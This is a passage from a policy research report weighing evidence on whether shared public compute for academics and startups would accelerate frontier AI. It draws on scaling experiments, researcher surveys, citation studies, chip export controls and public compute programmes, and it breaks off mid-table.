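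The team first changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as its activation function or its optimiser. Each change improved training efficiency by a factor of less than 2. Together with the switch from the older design to the transformer, the changes made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would predict 21.7 times, so their effects overlapped.

Then they trained transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a design that language researchers used before the transformer) at a range of sizes, all under 30 million parameters. For each design they fitted a curve of the form

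L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α).

L is the model's error, C is its training compute, and 1.9 is an estimate of the error that even a perfect model would make. The exponent α, which measures how quickly the error falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage, the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's, therefore grows as C^0.39. Ten times more compute makes this advantage about 2.4 times bigger.

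In the experiments themselves, the transformer was 8 times as efficient at one level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower level. Extending the curves to the compute of a notable model in 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP) gives the following breakdown:

- The switch from LSTMs to an early form of the transformer accounts for a factor of 352.
- Better balance between model size and amount of data accounts for 3.7. Developers are assumed to have followed a 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues until the "Chinchilla" study of 2022 corrected it.
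- Everything else accounts for 2.6.

Multiplying these gives a total gain of about 3,360. The first two gains both depend on scale, and together they make up 88 per cent of the total when measured in logarithms, the natural measure for gains that multiply.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic, since an earlier version of the paper used experiments below 10^18 FLOP to draw conclusions about 10^23. Extrapolating that far turns small errors in the exponents into very large errors in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if the gap between the exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve held fixed at 10^16 FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range. The final experiments took three days on eight V100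 chips, using computing from two academic centres, the MIT SuperCloud and the Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center.

The transformer took little compute to discover, and Gundlach and colleagues found a large advantage over the LSTM even in small experiments, so a group with a small cluster could have discovered it. The Chinchilla study took much more compute, which Barnett puts at 10^23 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work showing that Kaplan's team had got the balance between model size and training data wrong partly because its models were too small, and a group with a small cluster would probably have made the same mistake.

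The transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent of the gain on the logarithmic scale, and its inventors used less than a tenth of an H100's capacity, so weighting methods by their value does not automatically favour large experiments. However, a single discovery by an industrial lab is a poor guide to how often outsiders will make similar ones.

The results also mean that part of what looks like a steady flow of algorithmic discoveries may be the growing benefit of an old one. Gundlach and colleagues find that if developers keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, assuming that mixture of experts brings a constant gain of 2. Epoch AI points out that attributing all such progress to research effort overstates what extra research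 can achieve. That would apply to the rough estimate of the return to research by Cunningham and colleagues.

### Later evidence on data and mixture of experts

No one appears to have repeated the LSTM comparison at larger scale. The closest experiment from 2026 is Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which compared the effects of better models and better training data. They took seven published model recipes and seven public collections of text, from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

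Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The smaller gain from recipes fits the finding that most changes to the transformer since its invention have brought modest gains at small scale. The larger gain from data suggests that research on small clusters could concentrate on selecting and filtering text. Eight H100s could perform 10^19 FLOP in just over an hour, so a university could run many tests of that size.

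The benefit might not extend to frontier models, though. Patel and Han suggest that small models gain more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste, while large models can absorb poorer text and need a lot of it. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites a paper which found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Some data research also takes a lot of compute. One of the academic methods in Barnett's list, finishing training on high-quality text, comes from a paper whose experiments used 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP.

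Forethought also thinks that Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated the importance of scale. They treated the gain from mixture of experts as a constant 2, but two other studies found that it grows with compute, though they disagree about its size. One estimated a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP, and the other estimated 20 at 10^20 FLOP.

### Muon, from small models to a trillion parameters

Muon is an optimiser that moved from small experiments to very large models. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's weights after each training step, and AdamW has long been the usual choice. Muon adjusts each matrix of weights as a whole. It uses a series of matrix multiplications, called Newton–Schulz iteration, to even out the adjustment so that a few directions do not dominate.

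Muon is known for its use in public contests to train small models as quickly as possible. Keller Jordan and collaborators described it in a blog post and released the code publicly in 2024, according to the references in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

The Chinese company Moonshot AI then adapted the optimiser for larger models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), a paper on using the optimiser for fine-tuning, Moonshot's researchers added weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, and adjusted the size of the updates for each parameter. They trained a mixture-of-experts model called Moonlight, with 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, on 5.7 trillion tokens (word fragments). This took about 10^23 FLOP, by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Eight H100s would take well over a year to do this, and a thousand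 would take about four days.

It was still unclear whether Muon would work for the largest models. *Dion* (2025) considered a training run the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B. In theory, Muon would add only 0.5 per cent to the compute if no chip repeated another's work. But the existing software repeated work across many chips, so Muon's own calculations would have become a bottleneck.

Moonshot nevertheless used Muon for a model with a trillion parameters. *Dion3* (2026) attributes this to several fortunate circumstances. The training software of the time stored the weights in a way that suited Muon, but newer versions don't. Moonshot's model also consisted mostly of small matrices, which kept the extra calculations manageable. Moonshot divided the work between chips in a way that spread these calculations out with little communication. A company with a different design might have concluded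 that Muon was impractical.

The Muon case confirms that a method from public small-scale work can later be used to train a very large model. It is much weaker evidence that shared compute helps, because the first experiments probably needed too little compute for a subsidy to matter, and a company ran the large-scale tests. Open publication of the code may have been more important than free compute. Leading closed labs rarely disclose their optimisers, so it is unclear how many of them have adopted Muon.

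### Whether shared compute would have sped things up

Even if a small cluster could have found a method, giving small clusters to outsiders might not speed up frontier progress, for several reasons. One is that Barnett counted only the experiments in the final papers. Researchers also use compute on ideas that fail, and nobody knows how much. If every method really took ten times the published compute, the number that fit under GPT-2's training compute would drop from about 20 to 15 of the 36 on his list. At a hundred times, 12 would remain. The result therefore holds up even if the published figures are far too low, but mainly because nine of the methods are counted as needing no compute, a figure that stays at zero when multiplied. Failed attempts at those methods would have taken up time on large clusters too.

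Another obstacle is that new methods need testing at scale, which only some of the papers in Barnett's list included. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A frontier lab that reads about a promising method from a university still has to spend its own compute to find out whether it works, and it has less reason to try when small experiments are less reliable. Shared clusters large enough for a convincing test at intermediate scale might help more than many small grants that produce more untested ideas.

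Barnett's list also leaves out closed models and everything that happens after pretraining. This is a serious gap, since Patel and Han note that many of the gains of the past two years have come from reinforcement learning. In one common form, a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Forethought points to several studies in which small models stop improving early under this kind of training, probably because a model can't learn from successes until it has some. Forethought calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. If small models do have this limit, outsiders who can train only small models from scratch will have trouble contributing, although those who start from a strong open model may avoid part of the problem.

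History is also an uncertain guide because the amount of compute researchers have affects what they look for. Barnett, too, thinks scarcity could push them towards methods that suit small systems, and he expects it to make them run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. More compute might then change the kind of method they find as well as the number. It could bring their work closer to what frontier labs need, or let them be more wasteful.

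Finally, frontier labs might have found the same methods soon afterwards. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer before now, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the training compute of notable models. By their exponents, that would increase the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by a factor of roughly 1.7 every year. Labs would find such a method harder and harder to miss, so an outsider's discovery would bring it forward by only a limited time. The advantage of a compute-independent method does not grow with compute, so labs that overlook it this year are no more likely to notice it next year just because their models are larger. An outsider could therefore save them a longer delay, though usually for a smaller gain.

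## What surveys, publication records and chip export controls show

Reconstructions of past discoveries show what researchers could have found on a small cluster. How they would use a larger one depends on whether a lack of compute is holding them back. Researchers have answered this question directly in some surveys, and publication records show who publishes and on what hardware. In a few cases, outside events changed how much compute researchers had, which makes it easier to tell cause from effect.

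### What researchers say holds them back

In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the United States. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The survey drew on two lists, one of 27,172 authors who had published in 20 leading journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and one of 3,894 people in technical AI jobs, found through LinkedIn. Of these, 410 people completed the survey and another 123 answered part of it. Two-thirds of those who finished worked at universities and 29 per cent in industry. They make up only about 1.3 per cent of the people on the two lists, so they may not represent the field.

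The survey asked respondents what had mattered to their most significant recent project, and what they would spend money on first if their current or latest project's budget doubled.

| Answer | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very" or "extremely" important to the project's success | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First priority if the budget doubled | 52% | About 20% | About 20% |

Respondents had also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. In the past two years, 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute, but 43 per cent had never rejected one for that reason.

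The answers differed little between universities and companies. Academics had spent less money on compute for their most demanding project, but reported about as many GPU-hours. They may still have used less computing power, because an hour on an old gaming card counts the same as an hour on the newest data-centre chip. Academics were also more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

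The heaviest users of compute were the most worried about running short, especially those at universities. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people who like compute-intensive research choose it and then want more compute, so a programme open to everyone might mainly serve those who already have the most. That would be bad for equality but possibly good for frontier progress, since the heaviest users' work is probably the most similar to that of the leading labs.

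When the survey asked what the government could usefully provide, 325 people chose grants and 268 chose compute. This somewhat supports the economists' usual preference for cash, though respondents could choose both. CSET concluded that compute is not an "all-purpose lever" for AI progress, whether a government supplies it at home or withholds it from a rival.

An older survey appears to contradict this. Gelles and colleagues report that in 2019 Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked experts how much faster AI would progress with unlimited compute, and that most predicted an increase of 50 per cent or more. But the survey didn't include the same question about talent or data, so an expert could have expected a large gain from unlimited compute and an even larger one from unlimited talent.

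Two surveys from 2023 show how much reported limits on computing power depend on who is asked. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) covers 229 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Sixty-two per cent could use fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 people had more than 100 each and together had 86 per cent of all the GPUs in the survey. The journal *Nature* asked scientists of all kinds who had tried AI what kept them from using it more. Eighty per cent named a lack of skills and 35 per cent a lack of computing resources, according to *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2023). In that paper's own analysis of publications, having a supercomputer nearby was associated with more adoption of AI only in chemistry and medicine.

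CSET's survey also predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Gelles and colleagues thought compute held back only a small minority of AI researchers, chiefly those working on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such products. That minority has grown quickly. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers on foundation models rose from 2 per cent of those accepted at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35 per cent in 2024. If CSET repeated the survey, more people would probably name compute as a constraint.

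Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors, but asked what hardware they had used, not what they lacked. For 140 papers, they could compare the answers with the published text. Authors had used more GPUs than stated in 46 per cent of these papers and fewer in 15 per cent. Some explained that they had used the extra GPUs for experiments they left out of the paper. This supports the suspicion that published experiments, the only ones Barnett could count, understate the compute used to make a discovery, though the survey does not show by how much.

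### Who publishes as compute becomes more important

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) is the most ambitious attempt to measure how rising compute affects who does AI research. It uses the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest as a natural experiment. A neural network trained on GPUs won the contest, which surprised the field. Within a few years, AI researchers needed specialised chips, while researchers in most other areas of computer science did not.

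Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were on AI and 47 on other parts of computer science. They wanted to know how many papers a given group, such as large technology firms, would have published at the AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. Their model, the generalised synthetic control method, describes the number of papers Y from that group at conference i in year t as

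Y_it = θ_it δ_it + βx_it + λ_i f_t + α_i + η_t + ε_it.

Here δ is 1 for AI conferences from 2012 onwards and 0 otherwise, so θ is the effect of the shock. The total number of papers at the conference is x. The term α allows for lasting differences between conferences, and η for changes that affect all conferences in a year. The term f stands for unobserved trends, and λ for how closely each conference follows them. The model estimates the trends from the other conferences, and uses the years before 2012 to estimate how closely each AI conference followed them. It then predicts what would have happened at the AI conferences without the shock. The estimated effect is the average gap between the real figures and this prediction.

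| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

The paper's text gives the loss for universities ranked 201–300 as 8 in one place, but the table and introduction put it at about 14. Companies gained mostly through papers written with universities, which rose by 41 a year at each conference, compared with 8 for papers they wrote alone. They worked mainly with the top 50 universities. As checks, Ahmed and Wahed applied the method to software engineering conferences, which the shock should not have affected, and then tested a false shock date of 2009. Neither test showed an effect for the technology firms.

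These tests support the claim that something changed in AI in 2012, but they don't show that the change was in compute. The success of deep learning also made large private datasets more useful and specialists more expensive, and it gave companies a commercial reason to do AI research. Ahmed and Wahed base their case for compute in particular on the words used in the papers, which show that large technology firms published more on deep learning than universities did.

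The study also has little bearing on the speed of frontier progress. It measures which institutions appear on papers, and that mix could shift whether AI advances faster or slower. A professor who moves from a mid-ranked university to Google shifts papers from one group to another, and may well get more done with Google's chips. The 2012 shock itself came from a small team at the University of Toronto.

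### Academic models, large and small

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence about the frontier because it counts models as well as papers. Among 650 notable models, it examines those in the top quarter for training compute for their time. Academic labs produced about 65 per cent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

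Their most relevant example for shared compute is ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. At the time of the study, it was the largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabelled data) from an academically led team. The team used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government facility, but the model still took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for the largest industrial model. Even with access to a leading public machine, the team was therefore far from the frontier in scale.

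Universities have since bought more chips, but they still have far fewer than industry. According to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, Harvard bought 384 H100s in 2023, and in 2024 Princeton and the University of Texas at Austin announced purchases of 300 and 600. In the week of Princeton's announcement, Meta said it would buy 350,000.

The gap between typical projects is much smaller. Besiroglu and colleagues recorded the hardware described in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning. Teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. Many company researchers had machines similar to those at universities, but about 30 per cent of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics.

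Academics have adapted partly by studying models that companies release. After Google published BERT, an early language model, in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers that studied it or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. In Hao and colleagues' sample of papers on foundation models, 49 per cent were about running finished models, 36 per cent about adapting them and 13 per cent about pretraining. Only the pretraining papers used significantly more GPUs. More compute for researchers like these would therefore mainly support work on existing models, unless it led them to change subject. Some of that work could still contribute to frontier progress, since companies now work hard to improve models after pretraining.

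### Whether more chips bring more influence

If compute were the main reason some research is more influential, papers that used more of it should be cited much more. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, tested this on 13,921 papers from three leading NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper that gave enough detail, they multiplied the number of GPUs in its largest set-up by the peak speed of each GPU.

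Hardware was far more concentrated than citations. Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90 per cent of the hardware capacity but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations. Of the papers in this top fifth, 14.5 per cent were among the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1 per cent of the others. After allowing for year, conference and topic, Chen and colleagues found that a paper with ten times the hardware capacity ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations among papers on the same topic from the same year, but hardware explained almost none of the remaining variation.

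These figures have several weaknesses. Only 38.5 per cent of the papers gave both the type and the number of GPUs. The measure counts hardware capacity, not how long anyone used it. Well-equipped groups also often have famous members, whose papers attract citations for reasons other than their hardware.

A more basic problem is that percentiles only rank papers against each other. If every NLP researcher had ten times as many GPUs, the field might advance much faster, but the average paper would still be at the 50th percentile. The study can show whether compute helps one paper outrank another, but not what more compute would do for the field.

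Among NLP papers that gave their hardware, median capacity grew about 1.7 times a year, from about 91 trillion FLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. The 2025 figure equals four A100s, the Nvidia data-centre chips that came before the H100. The capacity used to invent the pretraining methods on Barnett's list grew 2.14 times a year. The comparison is rough, since far more papers gave their hardware in 2025 than in 2020, but it suggests that the typical NLP researcher is falling further behind the people who invent methods for large models.

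Hao and colleagues found similar results for foundation models. An institution's number of GPUs was only modestly related to how often its papers were cited, while its total computing speed was more strongly related. They also compared accepted and rejected papers at ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences they studied that publishes its rejections. Accepted papers had used more GPUs on average, but the distributions were very similar.

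### What happens when researchers get more computing time

Comparisons between well-equipped and poorly equipped groups are hard to interpret because better researchers may get more chips. *Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) addresses this problem using the records of XSEDE, a programme that gave American researchers free time on a network of supercomputers until 2022.

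Researchers applied to XSEDE for a certain amount of computing time. A committee then recommended how much each project needed, without knowing how much was available or what others had asked for. Demand always exceeded supply, so the programme cut the recommendations by a formula. How much a project lost depended on the size of its recommendation, on the share of its funding that came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), and on how busy the machines were that quarter. The last of these has nothing to do with the quality of the project. Boudou and McKeon therefore estimated

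ln(papers) = β × (share of the recommendation received) + δ × ln(recommendation) + γ × (share of NSF funding) + controls,

where the controls allow for differences between fields and years. The coefficient β compares projects that needed similar amounts of computing time but were lucky or unlucky in how much they got.

Across 711 projects, receiving an extra 10 percentage points of the recommended time led to about 15 per cent more papers. The researchers also moved to newer and less popular topics, and some tried subjects they hadn't worked on before. Their papers received fewer citations, although they appeared in journals of similar quality. Boudou and McKeon think this is because unusual topics have fewer readers.

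An effect of this size is surprising. The average project received 90 per cent of its recommendation, so another 10 percentage points would be about 11 per cent more computing time. If that produced 15 per cent more papers, output would be rising faster than compute, whereas Gan's model of frontier research assumes that it rises much more slowly. Perhaps many projects were just short of what they needed to finish another simulation. The way the study counts papers may also affect the result. It identifies most of them by their acknowledgement of XSEDE, so if a researcher with a larger allocation moved work there from another machine, the count would rise even if total output did not. The study also leaves out projects for which it found no papers.

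XSEDE's users were also not mainly AI researchers. The most common fields in the sample were materials research and biophysics, where scientists run large simulations based on known physical laws.

The arrival of the first digital computers at American universities offers a clue about when compute matters most. *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026), a draft paper in economic history, studies 184 universities that received them between 1950 and 1970. These computers were a shared resource, because many universities kept them in a central facility for the whole campus, and the NSF made university-wide access a condition of its funding.

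Similar universities often got their first computer years apart, depending on who could find a donor or a grant. Aldighieri and Malpassi also knew which subjects had relied most on calculation by hand or by mechanical machine in the early 1940s. They could therefore measure the difference between calculation-heavy subjects and others at universities that had a computer, and compare it with the same difference at universities still waiting for one. This triple-difference design removes the effects of anything that helped a whole university or helped a subject everywhere.

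Ten years after a computer arrived, the calculation-heavy parts of the physical sciences were publishing about 15 per cent more papers relative to other parts, and their papers received about 22 per cent more citations. In the social sciences, the figures were 10 and 32 per cent. Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that computers helped most where scientists already knew what they wanted to calculate but had been unable to calculate it. In weather forecasting, for example, Lewis Fry Richardson set out the method in 1922, decades before a machine could run it.

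Citations rose in this study and fell in the XSEDE one, perhaps because a first computer makes new lines of research possible, while a slightly larger allocation supports side projects. If the same holds in AI, shared compute would most help researchers who have a promising method but cannot test it at scale, and would do little for those who are short of ideas or data.

### Why stated need and measured output disagree

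In CSET's survey, only about a fifth of researchers would have spent extra money on compute first, yet XSEDE's users produced many more papers when they got more compute. The samples partly explain the difference, since everyone in XSEDE's had already applied for supercomputer time, while CSET's included many people with modest needs. Heavy users in CSET's survey were much more worried about compute than the others, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

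Researchers also adapt their projects to the compute they have. One CSET respondent wanted more compute but deliberately chose projects that didn't depend on it, adding that "there are several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas." Such a researcher would rarely reject a project for lack of compute, because they would never have planned one that needed more. A survey about current projects therefore understates what a large increase in compute might change. This is consistent with XSEDE, whose users changed topics when they received more compute.

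Researchers who ask for compute may also overrate what it would do for them, particularly if it is free. In free-text answers to CSET's survey, some respondents complained that reviewers rejected papers for having too few experiments. More compute would help those papers get published, but if reviewers came to expect more experiments from everyone, the field might gain little.

Another reason the 2019 experts and the NLP citation study disagree is that the experts imagined unlimited compute for the whole field, while Chen and colleagues compared papers that competed with each other for attention. Both could be right, but neither result shows what would happen if universities received a little more compute and the leading companies stayed as they were, which is the situation most public programmes create.

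### Export controls as the reverse case

American export controls on AI chips reduced China's supply of compute. If compute matters as much to frontier progress as some of the models imply, Chinese developers should have fallen behind.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of equipment for making such chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which were nearly as fast at the arithmetic used in AI training but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A year later the government restricted those too. In 2025 it first blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the stricter rules.

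Chinese labs continued to release strong models. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and, according to its technical report, trained it on 2,048 H800s. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model that it presented as comparable to OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. In July 2025 Moonshot AI released the trillion-parameter model it had trained with Muon.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, those whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but these estimates don't measure China's lag, because Chinese companies keep some models closed and some open models come from elsewhere.

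A rough calculation suggests that four months is a smaller lag than a tenfold gap in compute would produce. Each year, training compute at the frontier has grown four- to fivefold and algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled, so effective compute has grown by a factor of 12 to 15 a year. At that rate, a developer with the same methods as the leaders but a tenth of their compute would be ten or eleven months behind. A four-month lag corresponds to a compute gap of only about 2.4 times. If Chinese developers really had a tenth of the leaders' compute, something else must have made up for a factor of about four.

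Chinese labs may have had more compute than the controls suggest. DeepSeek's parent company, an investment fund, reportedly bought about 10,000 A100s before the first rules took effect, and Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until late 2023. The original rules covered shipments of chips but not remote use, so a Chinese company could rent chips in another country over the internet. Smuggling added an unknown number more. The Chinese state also supplied compute. Government-backed labs such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence gave support for training large models that Besiroglu and colleagues describe as unrivalled. To the extent that these sources replaced the missing chips, the controls did not test what happens when compute is scarce.

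Better methods are another explanation, and Barnett's findings on compute caps make it plausible. But DeepSeek published its methods, so leading labs could use them too, and a method that everyone adopts moves the frontier forward without narrowing the gap. For this explanation to hold, Chinese developers would have had to keep finding improvements that the leaders lacked or ignored.

Chinese labs may also have learned from the outputs of stronger models, which is called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. Epoch AI judges that distillation can make a compute gap several times smaller, which is roughly enough to explain the missing factor of four, although both figures are very uncertain. Distillation would also explain why Chinese labs have stayed a few months behind without overtaking, because a lab can't learn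 from another's model until that model exists.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his answer matches those of the heavy users in CSET's survey. DeepSeek's short lag does not prove him wrong, because with more chips the company might have led in some areas.

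The effects of restricting chips are also an imperfect guide to the effects of sharing compute, because the controls mainly affected companies with hundreds of engineers and enough money to buy whatever chips they could find. Such companies can respond to scarcity by rewriting their training software or renting machines abroad. A university group usually has neither the staff nor the money for this, so the resilience of Chinese labs is weak evidence that academics could manage as well without more compute.

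## What public and pooled compute programmes have produced

Most public compute programmes began by serving university researchers, and several now also serve companies. Most of the records on these programmes come from the agencies that run them. The records show how much compute the programmes give out and who receives it, but contain much less about results.

### Who gets how much

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is an American programme that grew out of plans for a national research cloud. The National Science Foundation has led it as a pilot since January 2024, combining public supercomputers with chips, software and credits from companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million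 over five years to turn the pilot into a permanent service with a single portal, training and user support.

These users share few chips. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated the initial capacity at 3.77 exaFLOPS, or about 5,000 H100s, and noted that no single project could use all of it. The largest machine in that estimate, Summit, closed in late 2024. A list the NAIRR Pilot (2025) gave to applicants shows 1,360 H100-class chips on federally supported machines and about 1,700 older chips. Together these are equivalent to roughly 1,700 H100s, or about two for each of the 900 teams if all were computing at once.

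Companies also contribute computing time. Voltage Park, a cloud provider, promised a million H100-hours, according to ExecutiveGov's *Voltage Park Partners with US National Science Foundation*. NVIDIA gives projects at least four of its DGX servers for a month or more, or at least about 23,000 GPU-hours. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on what a project could request.

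Some of the newest US funding is for purposes other than training large models. In November 2026 the chip company SambaNova (2026) announced a $5 million NSF award to expand a system in Texas that runs already trained models for scientists. NSF is also starting a $100 million programme for up to ten regional hubs. It will pay for coordination and for training people, while states, universities, companies and donors pool the machines.

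The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has more modern chips. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each roughly equal to an H100, in the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol, and 1,024 Intel GPUs in Cambridge. Researchers can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours to test their code, and small companies up to 20,000 to develop products. The government's *AI Open Access call* offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours per project in summer 2026. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes this route as open to anyone whose work fits scientific priorities such as nuclear fusion, new materials and medical research.

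British startups have had their own route to public compute since March 2026, when Sovereign AI, a government unit with up to £500 million to support AI companies, offered them up to a million GPU-hours each. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* valued this access at about £20 million a year. In June, Sovereign AI doubled the amount on offer.

In the EU, EuroHPC is building a network of 19 "AI Factories", which combine supercomputers with data, training and technical support. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), the largest have about 25,000 AI processors each. Startups and other small companies use the machines free of charge, while larger firms pay. EXCELLERAT's *Open calls and funding* describes a "Fast Lane" for requests of up to 50,000 GPU-hours and a separate route for larger ones. The upper limit on the Spanish machine MareNostrum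 5 is about 4.6 million GPU-hours per proposal, according to EuroHPC guidance that the grants website Granted AI reproduces.

The EU also plans "Gigafactories" with more than 100,000 processors each. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) invites bids for up to seven. Companies will run them, and governments will buy some of the computing time. EuroHPC expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and wants the sites to open within 18 months, so they are unlikely to affect any frontier model before 2028.

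India's government subsidises GPU rental from private cloud companies, so researchers and startups pay about 65 rupees an hour per GPU, less than a dollar. A minister told parliament in March 2026 that the scheme had signed up 38,231 GPUs and approved 190 projects, 78 of them with government entities and 46 with startups and other small firms, according to New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes an unnamed person familiar with the scheme as saying that it pays the whole compute bill for companies building general-purpose models, compared with 40 per cent for other work.

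### How these amounts compare with a frontier model

Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that more than 200 applicants asked for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months. If every chip had the capacity of an H100 and ran at 40 per cent of its peak, a good rate for a large training run, the total would be

67 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

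Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a frontier model it released in July 2025. All the British requests together therefore come to about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, and the model was nearly a year old when the government published the figure for the requests. The average request, about 335,000 hours, is roughly a thousandth of what Grok 4 used.

The same conversion gives the size of individual grants:

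| Compute | GPU-hours | FLOP | Share of Grok 4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK grant for testing code | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1/35,000 |
| Largest EU "Fast Lane" grant | 50,000 | 7.2 × 10^22 | 1/7,000 |
| Largest UK startup grant | 1 million | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1/350 |
| Largest UK open-access grant | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1/250 |
| Maximum for one proposal on MareNostrum 5 | 4.6 million | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1/75 |
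| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 48 million | 6.9 × 10^25 | 1/7 |

The startups asked for more hours than Isambard-AI can supply in a year, and they were only one of several groups competing for time on it. But they may have asked for more than they need, because the time is free and applicants lose little by asking for too much.

The larger grants look much more useful for developing methods than for building frontier models. On the same assumptions, repeating all the experiments behind FP8-LM, one of the more compute-intensive methods on Barnett's list, would take about 76,000 GPU-hours, and repeating those behind multi-head latent attention would take about 110,000. A startup with the maximum grant could make several attempts of that size, including some that fail.

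### Models trained on public machines

A few groups have used public supercomputers to train general-purpose language models from scratch. The training compute in this table is calculated with the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The figures for the leading models come from the same rule, Sastry and colleagues, and Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Public machine | Training FLOP | Leading model of the time | Ratio |
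|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | Jean Zay, France | 3.9 × 10^23 | PaLM (2.5 × 10^24) | 1/7 |
| OLMo 7B | February 2024 | LUMI, Finland | 1.0 × 10^23 | GPT-4 (2 × 10^25) | 1/200 |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | Alps, Switzerland | 6.3 × 10^24 | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) | 1/80 |

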